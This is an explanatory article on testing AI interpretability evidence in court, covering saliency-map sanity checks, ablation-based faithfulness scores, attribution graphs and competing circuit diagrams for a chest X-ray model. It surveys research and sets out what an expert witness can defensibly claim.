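A reproducible map may still depend little on the model. A side marker is a white letter on a dark background, and software that only traces edges would highlight it on every X-ray. In a randomised control, the expert scrambles the weights in a copy of the model, which destroys what it learned, and runs the saliency tool on the copy. If the corner with the marker is just as red in the copy's map, the original map is not evidence that the model learned anything about markers.

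Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this control to test several popular tools. In some tests, they scrambled the network's layers cumulatively, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back. In others, they scrambled only one layer. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Those networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new images, so a map that explained real learning should have changed.

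The team compared the maps by eye and with several measures of similarity. One of these, rank correlation, orders the pixels by importance in each map and compares the orders, so that 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The results differed by tool:

- Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the team scrambled the weights, so they passed.
- Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients along the way, gave nearly the same map however badly the team damaged the network. A combination of this tool with Grad-CAM also failed.
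- Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the scrambling began, but only when the team took account of whether each value was positive or negative. When they ignored the sign, the maps stayed similar, and an observer could still make out the shape of a bird after the team had scrambled several blocks of layers.

The result for integrated gradients is the most worrying for a courtroom, because a juror would see a bird in both maps and might reasonably conclude that the model had recognised it. The expert should therefore report a number alongside the pictures and show positive and negative values in different colours.

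A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), criticises the test itself, arguing that the task can confound the results. For example, in a photograph with only one object, a tool may highlight that object whether or not the network has learned anything. On images specially designed to contain several objects, guided backpropagation also passed. The paper still accepts the test's basic idea that nobody should explain a model with a tool whose output does not depend on the model.

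Recent work treats scrambling a network's layers as one check among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) presents a new saliency tool whose maps hardly changed when the team scrambled a network's last three layers (similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00). The team left the earlier layers intact, so the maps could still have depended on what the network learned there. An expert using such a tool would need to scramble those layers too. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) adds a second control, which shuffles the image's pixels and checks that the map changes.

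*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a paper on weather models, combines tests that scramble the model's weights with tests that delete parts of the input. It runs these tests on 50 randomly chosen predictions and on the 50 with the largest errors. A chest-scan expert should do something similar, because a tool that works on typical scans may not work on the mistakes that lead to lawsuits.

Passing the control is only a minimal requirement. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which several kinds of interpretability tool found plausible explanations in random networks, and it calls ruling out such false findings "a low bar". A map can depend on the trained weights and still highlight the wrong part of the scan.

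### Changing what the map highlights

The expert can test the map more strictly by replacing the marker and rerunning the model, but this test also needs a comparison. *AnswerMap* (2026) tests maps of models that answer questions about images by removing the highlighted region and, separately, a random region of the same size. If the map is faithful, removing the highlighted region should make a correct answer wrong, and removing the random one should not. The expert should also alter some blue regions. If changing the lungs moves the score as much as changing the marker, the map has misled the jury about the lungs.

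The result depends heavily on how she removes a region. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that a score may fall simply because the altered image looks like nothing in the training data. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured this effect with a model that classifies breast MRI scans. For each saliency tool, they removed 5% of the scan at a time, starting with the parts the tool rated most important, and recorded the model's confidence at each step. If the tool ranks the parts well, confidence should fall quickly, which gives a low average. They compared each tool's average with the average from removing parts in random order.

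When the team replaced the removed parts with a black darker than anything in the test scans, random removal scored 0.355 and the tools scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so the tools appeared almost useless. When the team made the model ignore the removed parts instead, random removal scored 0.512 and the two best tools scored 0.336. The choice of replacement also changed which of those two tools came first.

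An opponent could exploit this by choosing the replacement that makes the plaintiff's map look worst, and her own expert could choose the one that makes it look best. Both should choose a method before they see the results, or report the results of several. Replacing the marker with a real one from another hospital is better than covering it with a black square, because the edited scan still resembles those in the training data.

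Poolpol and colleagues also found that most of the maps they tested for specific diagnoses highlighted the tumour in malignant cases, even though the tools' scores on the removal test differed substantially. A radiologist's approval therefore cannot replace the removal test. The study covered only one task and used a model that was right only 57% of the time, so the tools may rank differently on a chest-scan model.

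Some researchers avoid unfamiliar images by retraining. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes a test that removes the most highlighted pixels from all the training images and trains a new model on what is left. If the new model does much worse, the removed pixels contained useful information. This is a reasonable way to compare tools, but it gives little evidence about the plaintiff's scan, because the new model never scored it.

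### Models with a known answer

Changing the marker can show that the red corner is right for one scan. To find out how often the tool is right, the expert needs to test it on models whose behaviour she already knows. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used images that each contained a digit and a shape. One model had learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, so a good tool should highlight different objects for the two models on the same image, and the tools tested did.

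The plaintiff's expert could train one model on X-rays in which the marker always indicates the diagnosis, and another on X-rays with markers assigned at random. The tool should highlight the corner for the first model but not for the second. She needs both models, since a tool that always highlighted the corner would get a perfect result on the first. She should report how often the tool found the planted shortcut and how often it raised a false alarm.

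The *Semrau* objection is that success on planted flaws may not carry over to the hospital's model. The expert can partly answer it by planting weaker shortcuts, such as a marker that matches the diagnosis only 70% of the time, and by using the same network design as the hospital's model.

### Feature visualisations and ordinary images

Feature visualisations need an additional test because the software creates images that no hospital would produce. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked in *Don't trust your eyes* whether a network processes these images the same way as real ones. They used the last layer of a well-known image classifier, where each unit has a known function, such as recognising cats. If a "cat" visualisation explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

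The team set a scale on which 1 was the typical similarity between two photographs of the same kind of object and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different kinds. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations scored close to 0. In those layers, the network's "cat" visualisation was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a picture of a pizza was. Similarity rose in the last third, but the team concluded that the visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

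The experiment tested one common method on the last layer of one network, so an expert could repeat it on the chest-scan model and get a better result. The team's mathematical argument is harder to rebut. A feature visualisation approximates the input that gives the highest activation, and the highest point of a function reveals very little about the rest of it. The team proved that, for neural networks in general, even knowing both the highest and lowest activations does not guarantee that someone can predict which of the two a new image's activation will be closer to. Only very simple functions, such as a straight line with one input, allow reliable predictions.

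Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a model but not to confirm a claim about it. They also recommend always showing them with other evidence, such as real examples. In the chest-scan case, a visualisation that looks like a letter would be a good reason to test whether the unit responds to markers. The expert could then add markers to real scans or remove them and measure the unit's activation, and those measurements would be better evidence than the picture.

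Someone who controls a model can also build it so that its saliency maps or feature visualisations are misleading but its answers hardly change. An expert who receives a model from the other side should therefore never rely on either kind of picture alone.

### When the tools disagree

If the hospital's expert runs a different saliency tool, her map may look nothing like the plaintiff's. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 had often seen tools disagree about the same prediction. The team then compared six tools, including on a model trained on COMPAS data, which records criminal defendants' histories and their estimated risk of reoffending. The model had only seven inputs, but 10 of the 15 pairs of tools ranked them in partly opposite orders for several defendants.

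For photographs, agreement between tools depended on how they divided the image. SHAP and the related tool LIME, which both hide whole segments, had a rank correlation of about 0.90. Integrated gradients and an averaged gradient map, which both work on single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Agreement between tools can also be misleading, because similar tools such as SHAP and LIME may share errors. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that tools satisfying the usual mathematical requirements tend to give similar results. A lawyer should not present agreement among three such tools as independent confirmation.

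Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners what they do when tools disagree. In 86% of the responses, they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite tool, or did not know what to do. An expert who does the same would struggle to show under Rule 702 that her method is reliable. She should choose the tool for what it measures, before seeing any maps, and disclose every tool she tried.

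*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different tools agree about them. A hospital could ask for this when it buys its next model, but the technique can't help with version 1.0. Even for a new model, agreement would not prove that the tools were right.

### The impossibility theorem

An opponent may go further and argue that saliency maps can't work even in principle. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about tools that are both complete and linear. A tool is complete if its values add up to the difference between the score and the average score at the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's value depends only on that input's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

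Suppose someone uses one of these values to decide whether a model's score responds to modest changes in an input. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly answering yes, and specificity is the chance of correctly answering no. The theorem shows that, for any decision rule, the worst-case sensitivity and specificity add up to no more than 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

If a model has one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, a complete tool must report the model's score at 1 minus its score at 0.

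- Model A's score climbs from 0 to 1 by the time the input reaches 0.5, and then stays flat. The tool reports 1, yet small changes around the actual input have no effect.
- Model B's score starts at 0.5, climbs to 1 and then falls steeply, passing through 0.5 again at the actual input. The tool reports 0, yet small changes have a large effect.

The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question and that the model type is flexible enough to take shapes like these, as most neural networks are.

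The theorem concerns the worst case across a large family of models, and a particular trained model may behave much better. The hospital's lawyer could quote the theorem as proof that saliency maps are no better than guessing, but would be overstating it. It also doesn't cover Grad-CAM, whose values need not add up to a particular total. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that plain gradients are reliable for small enough changes.

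Their experiments are harder to dismiss. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked the tools' answers by changing the inputs and rerunning the networks. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Simpler tools sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every tool performed close to chance on images. However, the image tests were about single pixels, while the plaintiff's claim is about a whole marker.

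Several later papers refine the result:

- *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that standard tools can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It also proves a positive result for tools that give credit to groups of inputs, which supports dividing an X-ray into meaningful regions.
- Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave, beyond what its answer already reveals. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, but become informative if its score is known to change slowly and steadily. The proofs cover tables of data and not images. Still, an expert could strengthen a gradient map by showing that the score changes smoothly around the plaintiff's scan.
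- *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a computer-checked proof, that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. One partial remedy is to average over many models, but only one model scored the plaintiff.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model many times instead. In their example, a watermark covers ten pixels of an X-ray. If the score can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful response more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The plaintiff's expert needs only a few runs, because the claim concerns one marker and not every possible change.

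### What the witness may say

Each test supports a different sentence of testimony. The expert may say only the sentences supported by tests she has run, and she should fill in the numbers from her own results.

| Test passed | Saliency map | Feature visualisation |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the picture | "Integrated gradients, run on version 1.0 and her original scan from a black baseline, give this map." | "These settings and these five random starting images give these pictures for this unit." |
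| Randomised control | "The map depends on what the model learned. A scrambled copy gave a clearly different map." | "A scrambled copy of the model did not produce these letter shapes." |
| Changing the image | "Replacing this marker changed her score more than altering any of 200 other patches of the same size." | "Adding this style of marker to real scans increased this unit's activation." |
| Known answer | "In models I trained to use a marker, the tool found it this often. In models that ignored the marker, it raised this many false alarms." | "For units whose function I already knew, the pictures showed the right pattern this often." |
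| Comparison with ordinary images | Does not apply | "The model processes this picture much as it processes real scans with the marker." |

None of this allows the expert to say that the map shows how the model reached its decision, or that every patch of colour is correct. The feature visualisation supports even fewer claims about the plaintiff, because a unit can respond strongly to a marker without affecting the score. To use the traditional words, she could testify that the map "fairly and accurately represents the integrated gradients of the pneumonia score, measured from a black image, for this scan in version 1.0".

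## Testing circuit diagrams against the model

A saliency map can show at most that the marker mattered to the plaintiff's score, not how the model got from the scan to that score. Her expert might therefore want a circuit diagram, with an arrow from a box labelled "corner letter" to one labelled "clinic with little pneumonia", and another from there to the low score. Jurors could follow the diagram like a story, but it contains many more claims than the map does. Any box, arrow or label could be wrong, and so could any omission.

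### Activation patching

Activation patching is one way to find a circuit. A researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect and saves the activations. She then repeats one run, but replaces the activations of one internal part with those from the other run. If the output changes, that part carries some of the difference between the inputs.

Suppose again that the plaintiff's scan scores 0.12, and 0.61 with another hospital's marker. The expert runs version 1.0 on the edited scan but gives one part the activations it had on the original. If the score drops from 0.61 to 0.20, that part accounts for 0.41 of the 0.49 difference, or about 84%. She repeats this for the other parts and for the connections between them. Those with large effects become the boxes and arrows of her diagram. The percentages don't have to add up to 100, because two parts can each account for 84% if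 one feeds the other.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that large effects alone do not establish a circuit, because the researcher must still check that each part is necessary. Unnatural edits can distort the results here too, and the choice between probabilities and raw scores can change which parts rank highest.

Most of this research concerns language models. In the standard test case, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", and researchers measure how strongly it favours "Mary" over "John". In 2023 a team led by Kevin Wang published a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Later researchers have tested this circuit more than any other.

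### Attribution graphs

The parts in a patching diagram are often large and do many unrelated jobs. Anthropic researchers tried to divide the model more finely. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to make an attribution graph, a circuit diagram for one answer to one prompt (the text given to the model):

1. Train a substitute for the parts of the model that process information at each word. The substitute uses a very large number of units called features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as Texas.
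2. Run the substitute on the prompt, and add "error nodes" to make up the difference wherever its results depart from the original's.
3. Freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on earlier words.
4. Calculate the arrows. Each one equals the activation of the feature where it starts multiplied by the strength of the link. If a "corner letter" feature has an activation of 3 and a link of −0.5 to the next feature, the arrow is −1.5.
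5. Prune the features and arrows with little influence on the answer.
6. Label the remaining features and group similar ones into boxes.

The substitute is a rough copy of the original model. For a small 18-layer research model, the largest substitute had 10 million features and chose the same next word as the original for 50% of the test prompts. The team excluded easy prompts by testing only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the largest substitute had 30 million features. Its average error in reproducing the original's internal results was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model.

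Once the researchers add the error nodes, the corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is built in, much as a bookkeeper can balance any set of accounts by adding a line for "miscellaneous". It does not prove that the substitute is accurate, though a witness could make it sound as if it did. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match also holds only for the input in question. Nobody can interpret an error node or trace what caused it. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused a disguised request for malicious software, because almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes.

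Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't show why the model attends to one place rather than another. The team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with three choices, and it correctly picked "(B) 1945". The graph traced the answer to a feature that was active on the correct option, but did not show how the model identified that option as correct. Some image models also use attention, and a graph of one might show that information from the corner of a scan affected the score without showing why the model used that corner.

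Pruning makes the graph readable, but the graph then explains less of the model's behaviour. The default settings typically remove about nine tenths of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour. The team gives the pruned graph a completeness score, which is roughly the share of the influence on important nodes that comes from features still in the graph. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

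A jury would probably see a much simpler diagram still. The published drawings have a handful of boxes, each standing for a group of features. The team chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these drawings explain, because the drawings leave out parts that are necessary but dull. An expert who quotes a completeness score should therefore say whether it applies to the drawing shown to the jury or to a larger graph the jury has not seen.

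Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes. As with saliency maps, the opponent should ask to see the graphs that the plaintiff's expert left out.

### The methods of 2026

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers from five organisations have since replicated and extended this work. Newer substitutes are somewhat better. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares several designs on 100 prompts, using completeness and a stricter replacement score, which measures the share of influence on the answer that starts at the input rather than at an error node. The new design scored 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement, compared with 0.894 and 0.577 for a simpler design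 with the same number of active features. A replacement score of 0.617 means that more than a third of the influence still came from errors.

Researchers have also applied the method to models that handle images, as the chest-scan model does. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds attribution graphs for a model that reads both pictures and text, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds graphs for FLUX.1, an image generator. Because a graph can be perfectly consistent with the substitute and still mispredict the original, *DifFRACT* also switches off features in the original model, one at a time, and compares the effects with the graph's predictions. An expert on the chest-scan model should do this too, because the original model scored the plaintiff's scan, not the substitute.

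### Who wrote the labels

The box labels are often the only words in a diagram that jurors understand. Ameisen and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, sometimes starting from a label an AI had proposed, and generally found human labels more reliable. They still made numerous mistakes when they looked only at examples of text that activated a feature. In one case, they thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could catch this mistake because there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers below 100 and they checked them all, which isn't possible for inputs such as X-rays.

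Some tools, such as the sparse autoencoder, find tens of thousands of features, too many to label by hand, so researchers usually use a language model to write the labels. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite the activations of one layer as a combination of a few active features, whereas the substitute in an attribution graph learns to imitate what part of the model does.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the randomised control to these labels. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to about 7 billion weights, and on copies with scrambled weights. A separate language model labelled 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. The team then gave that model passages with certain words marked, and had it judge from the label whether the marked words were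 the ones that activated the feature.

In many settings, labels from the scrambled models scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to about chance only when the researchers gave every word a new random code each time it appeared, which left the model with no consistent information about words.

The features did differ in a way the scores did not reflect. In the later layers of the trained models, features tended to respond to a wider variety of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. Features in the scrambled models mostly responded to one word or a few.

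A scrambled chest-scan model could similarly contain a feature that responds to white letters in corners, because the letters are in the scans. The label "corner letter" would be correct but would be no evidence that the model had learned anything from markers.

### One diagram, two faithfulness scores

To test a whole diagram, researchers disable everything outside it and see how much of the model's behaviour is left. They call this ablation. The usual faithfulness score is:

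(circuit − fully ablated) ÷ (full model − fully ablated)

"Full model" is the model's normal score, "circuit" is its score when only the parts in the diagram work normally, and "fully ablated" is its score when none of its parts do.

Suppose the expert tests her diagram on 200 scans with the plaintiff's style of marker. In the raw scores, which the software later converts to a scale from 0 to 1, the full model favours "no pneumonia" by 4.0 on average. She can disable a part of the model by setting its activations either to zero or to their average across many ordinary scans.

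| | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Circuit | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Fully ablated | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Calculation | 2.8 ÷ 3.5 | 2.5 ÷ 5.0 |
| Faithfulness | 80% | 50% |

Both figures are correct. Some researchers divide the circuit's score by the full model's, which would give about 83% and 38%. An expert who testifies that her diagram is "80% faithful" therefore tells the jury very little unless she explains what she did to the rest of the model. There is also no agreed pass mark. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, required at least 85%, which this diagram would not reach with either method.

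The instability is real. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested Wang's circuit for the "Mary and John" task, which had originally scored 87% on the simpler ratio. They changed one choice at a time:

- Disabling connections instead of whole parts raised the score substantially.
- Using activations from another sentence instead of averages lowered it.
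- Disabling parts at every word, and not only at the words the circuit left out, lowered it too.
- Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave a much higher figure than averaging the raw scores first.

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version that best matched the published circuit, with individual connections at specific words, had a typical score well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores also varied widely between sentences, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. This variation matters to the plaintiff because a circuit could average 80% over 200 scans and still score near zero on hers.

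Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used exactly the same method. An opponent could cite this under Rule 702 as a sign that the field lacks a standard. But the right method depends on what is being tested. Replacing activations with their averages preserves what chest X-rays have in common, so the circuit only has to explain why one scan scores differently from another. Replacing them with zeros removes that shared information too, so the circuit must also contain whatever the model needs to process a chest X-ray at all. Averages are probably the better choice for the plaintiff's claim about one marker.

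Other papers report similarly odd scores. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), one circuit had a faithfulness of 3.48 (348%) and another had 0.07. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits on variants of the task used to find them. One circuit, found using sentences with the names in one order, scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences with the names in another order. Low scores are not surprising here, because the circuits in that comparison contained only 5% of the model's connections. But an expert who tested this circuit only on sentences with the other name order would have missed the negative score.

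A high score can also be misleading. The forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* examines small language models trained with most of their weights set to zero, which makes their circuits easier to read. It uses software that searches for a small circuit that performs a given task well. On a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", the software found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

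The post gives other examples of circuits that performed well for the wrong reasons. In the extracted circuit, one node responded to questions, but in the original model it did not. In another test, the author ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 runs that performed well. Many of those circuits failed completely on a type of sentence the original model usually completed correctly. The author expects attribution graphs to be more faithful, because researchers do not prune them to maximise performance on a task, but says someone should check this. The plaintiff's expert could run the same check by asking her software for a circuit that links the marker to an absurd output. If it finds one easily, finding the "corner letter" circuit was not much of an achievement.

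### Testing a circuit like a hypothesis

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with three strict statistical tests:

- *Equivalence:* on a random example, the circuit and the full model should have roughly equal chances of outperforming each other.
- *Independence:* with the circuit removed, the performance of what is left should be unrelated to the full model's.
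- *Minimality:* every connection should matter. The researchers added random connections to the circuit and measured the effect of removing them. A real connection should matter more than nearly all of these.

The tests covered six circuits from earlier research. Two came from tiny models in which programmers had written the circuit into the weights, so the correct circuit was known. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models.

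| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two written by programmers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Predicting a variable name in notes on computer code | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "Mary and John" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year than the one given | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test came from GPT-2 small, the largest model in the study. Both were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But the team could remove about half the connections from the "later year" circuit, and about a fifth from the "Mary and John" circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. A diagram can therefore capture something real about the model and still include arrows that should not be there.

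A passing result also needs careful interpretation. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if they find no significant problem, but Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss one. An expert could make any diagram pass these tests by using too few scans. The opposing side should ask how many scans she used and whether the same test would have caught a diagram known to be wrong.

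### When several diagrams fit

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for more than one circuit for the same task. They found a circuit for the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of all the connections in either circuit, which is close to what chance would produce.

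With the rest of the model set to zero, each circuit chose the right name every time. When the team removed one circuit and kept the rest, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between two names. By these tests, either circuit looks like the mechanism. Two experts who each found one circuit could both testify that their diagram worked on its own and that the model failed without it, yet their diagrams would have almost nothing in common.

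The team then found 20 good circuits, and the more it found, the less they all had in common. It also found one with just three connections, but the researchers could exclude any one of these and still find another good circuit. They argue that a large network contains so many possible circuits that several will usually work.

The model may not use all of these circuits when it runs normally. Chen and colleagues think that overlapping mechanisms are part of its ordinary operation, but the nonsense-task experiment shows that a search can also assemble a working circuit from parts that were doing something else. Either possibility weakens a witness's claim that the one circuit they found is the explanation.

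Méloux and colleagues had raised the problem in 2025 with much simpler networks, small enough to search exhaustively. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which discusses their work, they found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks. Many remained when they kept only circuits that were both faithful and minimal, so an expert cannot always decide between competing diagrams by choosing the simplest.

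### Four ways to be wrong

*The Dead Salmons* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested so many points in the brain that some matched by chance, and they had not corrected for this. *The Dead Salmons* distinguishes four problems that people often treat as one when an explanation of an AI model is unreliable.

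| Failure | Meaning | Example in a diagram of the chest-scan model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance or on incidental choices | The "corner letter" box disappears when the expert uses another 200 scans |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | No diagram with ten boxes scores above 40% |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two diagrams with different boxes both score 80% |
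| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The evidence is about something other than what the witness says | The expert shows that the model detects the letter but testifies that it used the letter |

More scans can reduce estimation error, and a larger diagram may fix misspecification. Comparing the model with scrambled copies helps address a mismatch, and takes so little computation that the computing required is a poor reason to skip it. The probability that the real model would beat all 20 scrambled copies by chance is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

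None of this solves non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest problem. If two diagrams give the same predictions for every test an expert has run, running those tests on more scans won't distinguish between them. She needs a new experiment for which they predict different results. If she can't find one, the paper recommends reporting all the diagrams that fit rather than choosing one arbitrarily.

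Peer review does not reliably catch these problems. Lan and colleagues, who want a permanent system for auditing such research, cite a dispute over how small networks perform group operations, an abstract relative of arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) published contradictory accounts, and both papers seemed credible and had passed peer review. The accounts could not be compared directly because their experimental methods differed. Wu and colleagues (2025) later put both in a single framework and concluded that each was partly correct.

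If the first two teams had testified in 2024, the court would have had two qualified witnesses with published methods and incompatible diagrams. Whichever diagram a jury chose, it might have rejected evidence that was partly right. In a similar dispute over the chest-scan model, the judge could ask the experts to run each other's tests before trial. That would at least show whether they disagreed about the model or had measured different things.

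### The case for the diagrams

Researchers have used circuit diagrams to predict what a model will do, and some of those predictions have been specific and correct. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Their diagram showed a group of "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they suppressed those features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", as the diagram predicted. This is evidence that the "Texas" label describes what those features do in the model.

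The team also studied how the model wrote a rhyming couplet that ended in "rabbit". The graph suggested that the model had represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings before it started the last line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit".

The researchers chose the labels and groups before measuring these effects, which makes it harder to suspect that they fitted their explanation to the results. However, they warn that their procedure guarantees some of the effects on other features, so those effects are not independent evidence. They give the most weight to changes in the model's output, and a court should do the same.

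In broader tests, the graphs matched the model fairly well but not exactly. Ameisen and colleagues compared the graphs' predictions of how strongly one feature influences another with the effects of switching features off, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the corrected substitute and in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a short arrow deserves more trust than a long chain of arrows.

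Models with known circuits provide another kind of support. Miller and colleagues tested three automatic methods on two tiny networks whose weights came from a written program instead of training. The methods had previously seemed to miss parts of the true circuits, but the earlier researchers had defined those circuits by replacing activations with zeros and searched for them by substituting activations from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both steps, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly. The methods can therefore work, although the *Semrau* objection to planted flaws also applies to tiny programmed networks.

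Resemblance to a known circuit also isn't enough to show that a diagram is faithful to the model. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compares two search methods whose circuits both shared many parts with ones researchers had found earlier, yet one method's circuits were less faithful than the other's. An expert who defends her diagram by its resemblance to a published one would still need to test its faithfulness directly.

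When researchers find several circuits for a task, Chen and colleagues still consider each one meaningful, as one of several valid ways to perform it. *The Dead Salmons* similarly treats an explanation as a simplified model built to answer particular questions. Under that approach, the researcher states which questions the diagram should answer, what kinds of diagram she considered and how she measured errors. Others can then check whether the diagram answers those questions well, even if another diagram would too.

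A party could still choose the questions to suit its diagram, and the paper acknowledges that its approach cannot prevent this. But if the expert has to state her choice of questions, the opponent can challenge it. Asking fewer questions only makes it easier for other diagrams to pass, so it will not make a diagram unique.

### What "accurately represents" can mean

Two photographs of an intersection, taken from opposite corners, may look different and both be accurate. A witness who knows the place can explain how they fit together. Two different circuit diagrams can also both be accurate if each shows a set of connections that is enough to produce the behaviour. They conflict only when each expert claims that her diagram shows the way the model reached its answer.

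Suppose the plaintiff's diagram starts from the corner letter, the hospital's starts from the lungs, and each scores 80% for faithfulness. Both scores can be right, because the model may have two routes to a low output score, either of which is nearly enough by itself. Faithfulness scores are not shares of credit, so a juror who used them to divide responsibility between the letter and the lungs would get 160%.

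Redundant routes can also make a correct diagram fail a test. Suppose the expert switches off the part labelled "corner letter" and the score stays at 0.12. Another part may have carried the same information about the marker, as researchers have seen in language models, but the hospital would say that the diagram is wrong. To check, the expert can replace the marker in the scan itself, which removes the original from both routes. If the score then rises to 0.61, the marker mattered and the diagram was merely incomplete.

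So the test can work only if the witness says what the diagram represents. Some of these statements are easier to defend than others after someone finds a second diagram.

| Testimony | Evidence needed | Still true if another diagram fits equally well? |
|---|---|---|
| "With everything else set to its average, these connections reproduce 80% of the effect on these 200 scans." | The faithfulness calculation | Yes |
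| "When I replaced the activity of this part with its activity for the other marker, her score rose from 0.12 to 0.55." | An intervention in version 1.0 | Yes |
| "The model cannot use the marker without this part." | Switching the part off, and a search for other routes | Only if the other diagram also needs this part |
| "This is how the model reached her score." | Evidence that rules out every competing diagram | No |

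The plaintiff may not need the last statement. She claims that a different marker would have changed her score, and she can prove that without knowing the route. But the hospital might reply that the model uses the marker's style to identify the scanner and correct for its brightness, which would be sensible. On that account, the new marker raised the score to 0.61 only because it triggered the wrong correction.

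The route now matters, but both diagrams fit the results so far. The expert can tell them apart by keeping the new marker and adjusting the scan's brightness to match the other hospital's scanner. The score should fall back towards 0.12 if the hospital's diagram is right and stay near 0.61 if the plaintiff's is.

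## Laying and contesting the foundation at trial

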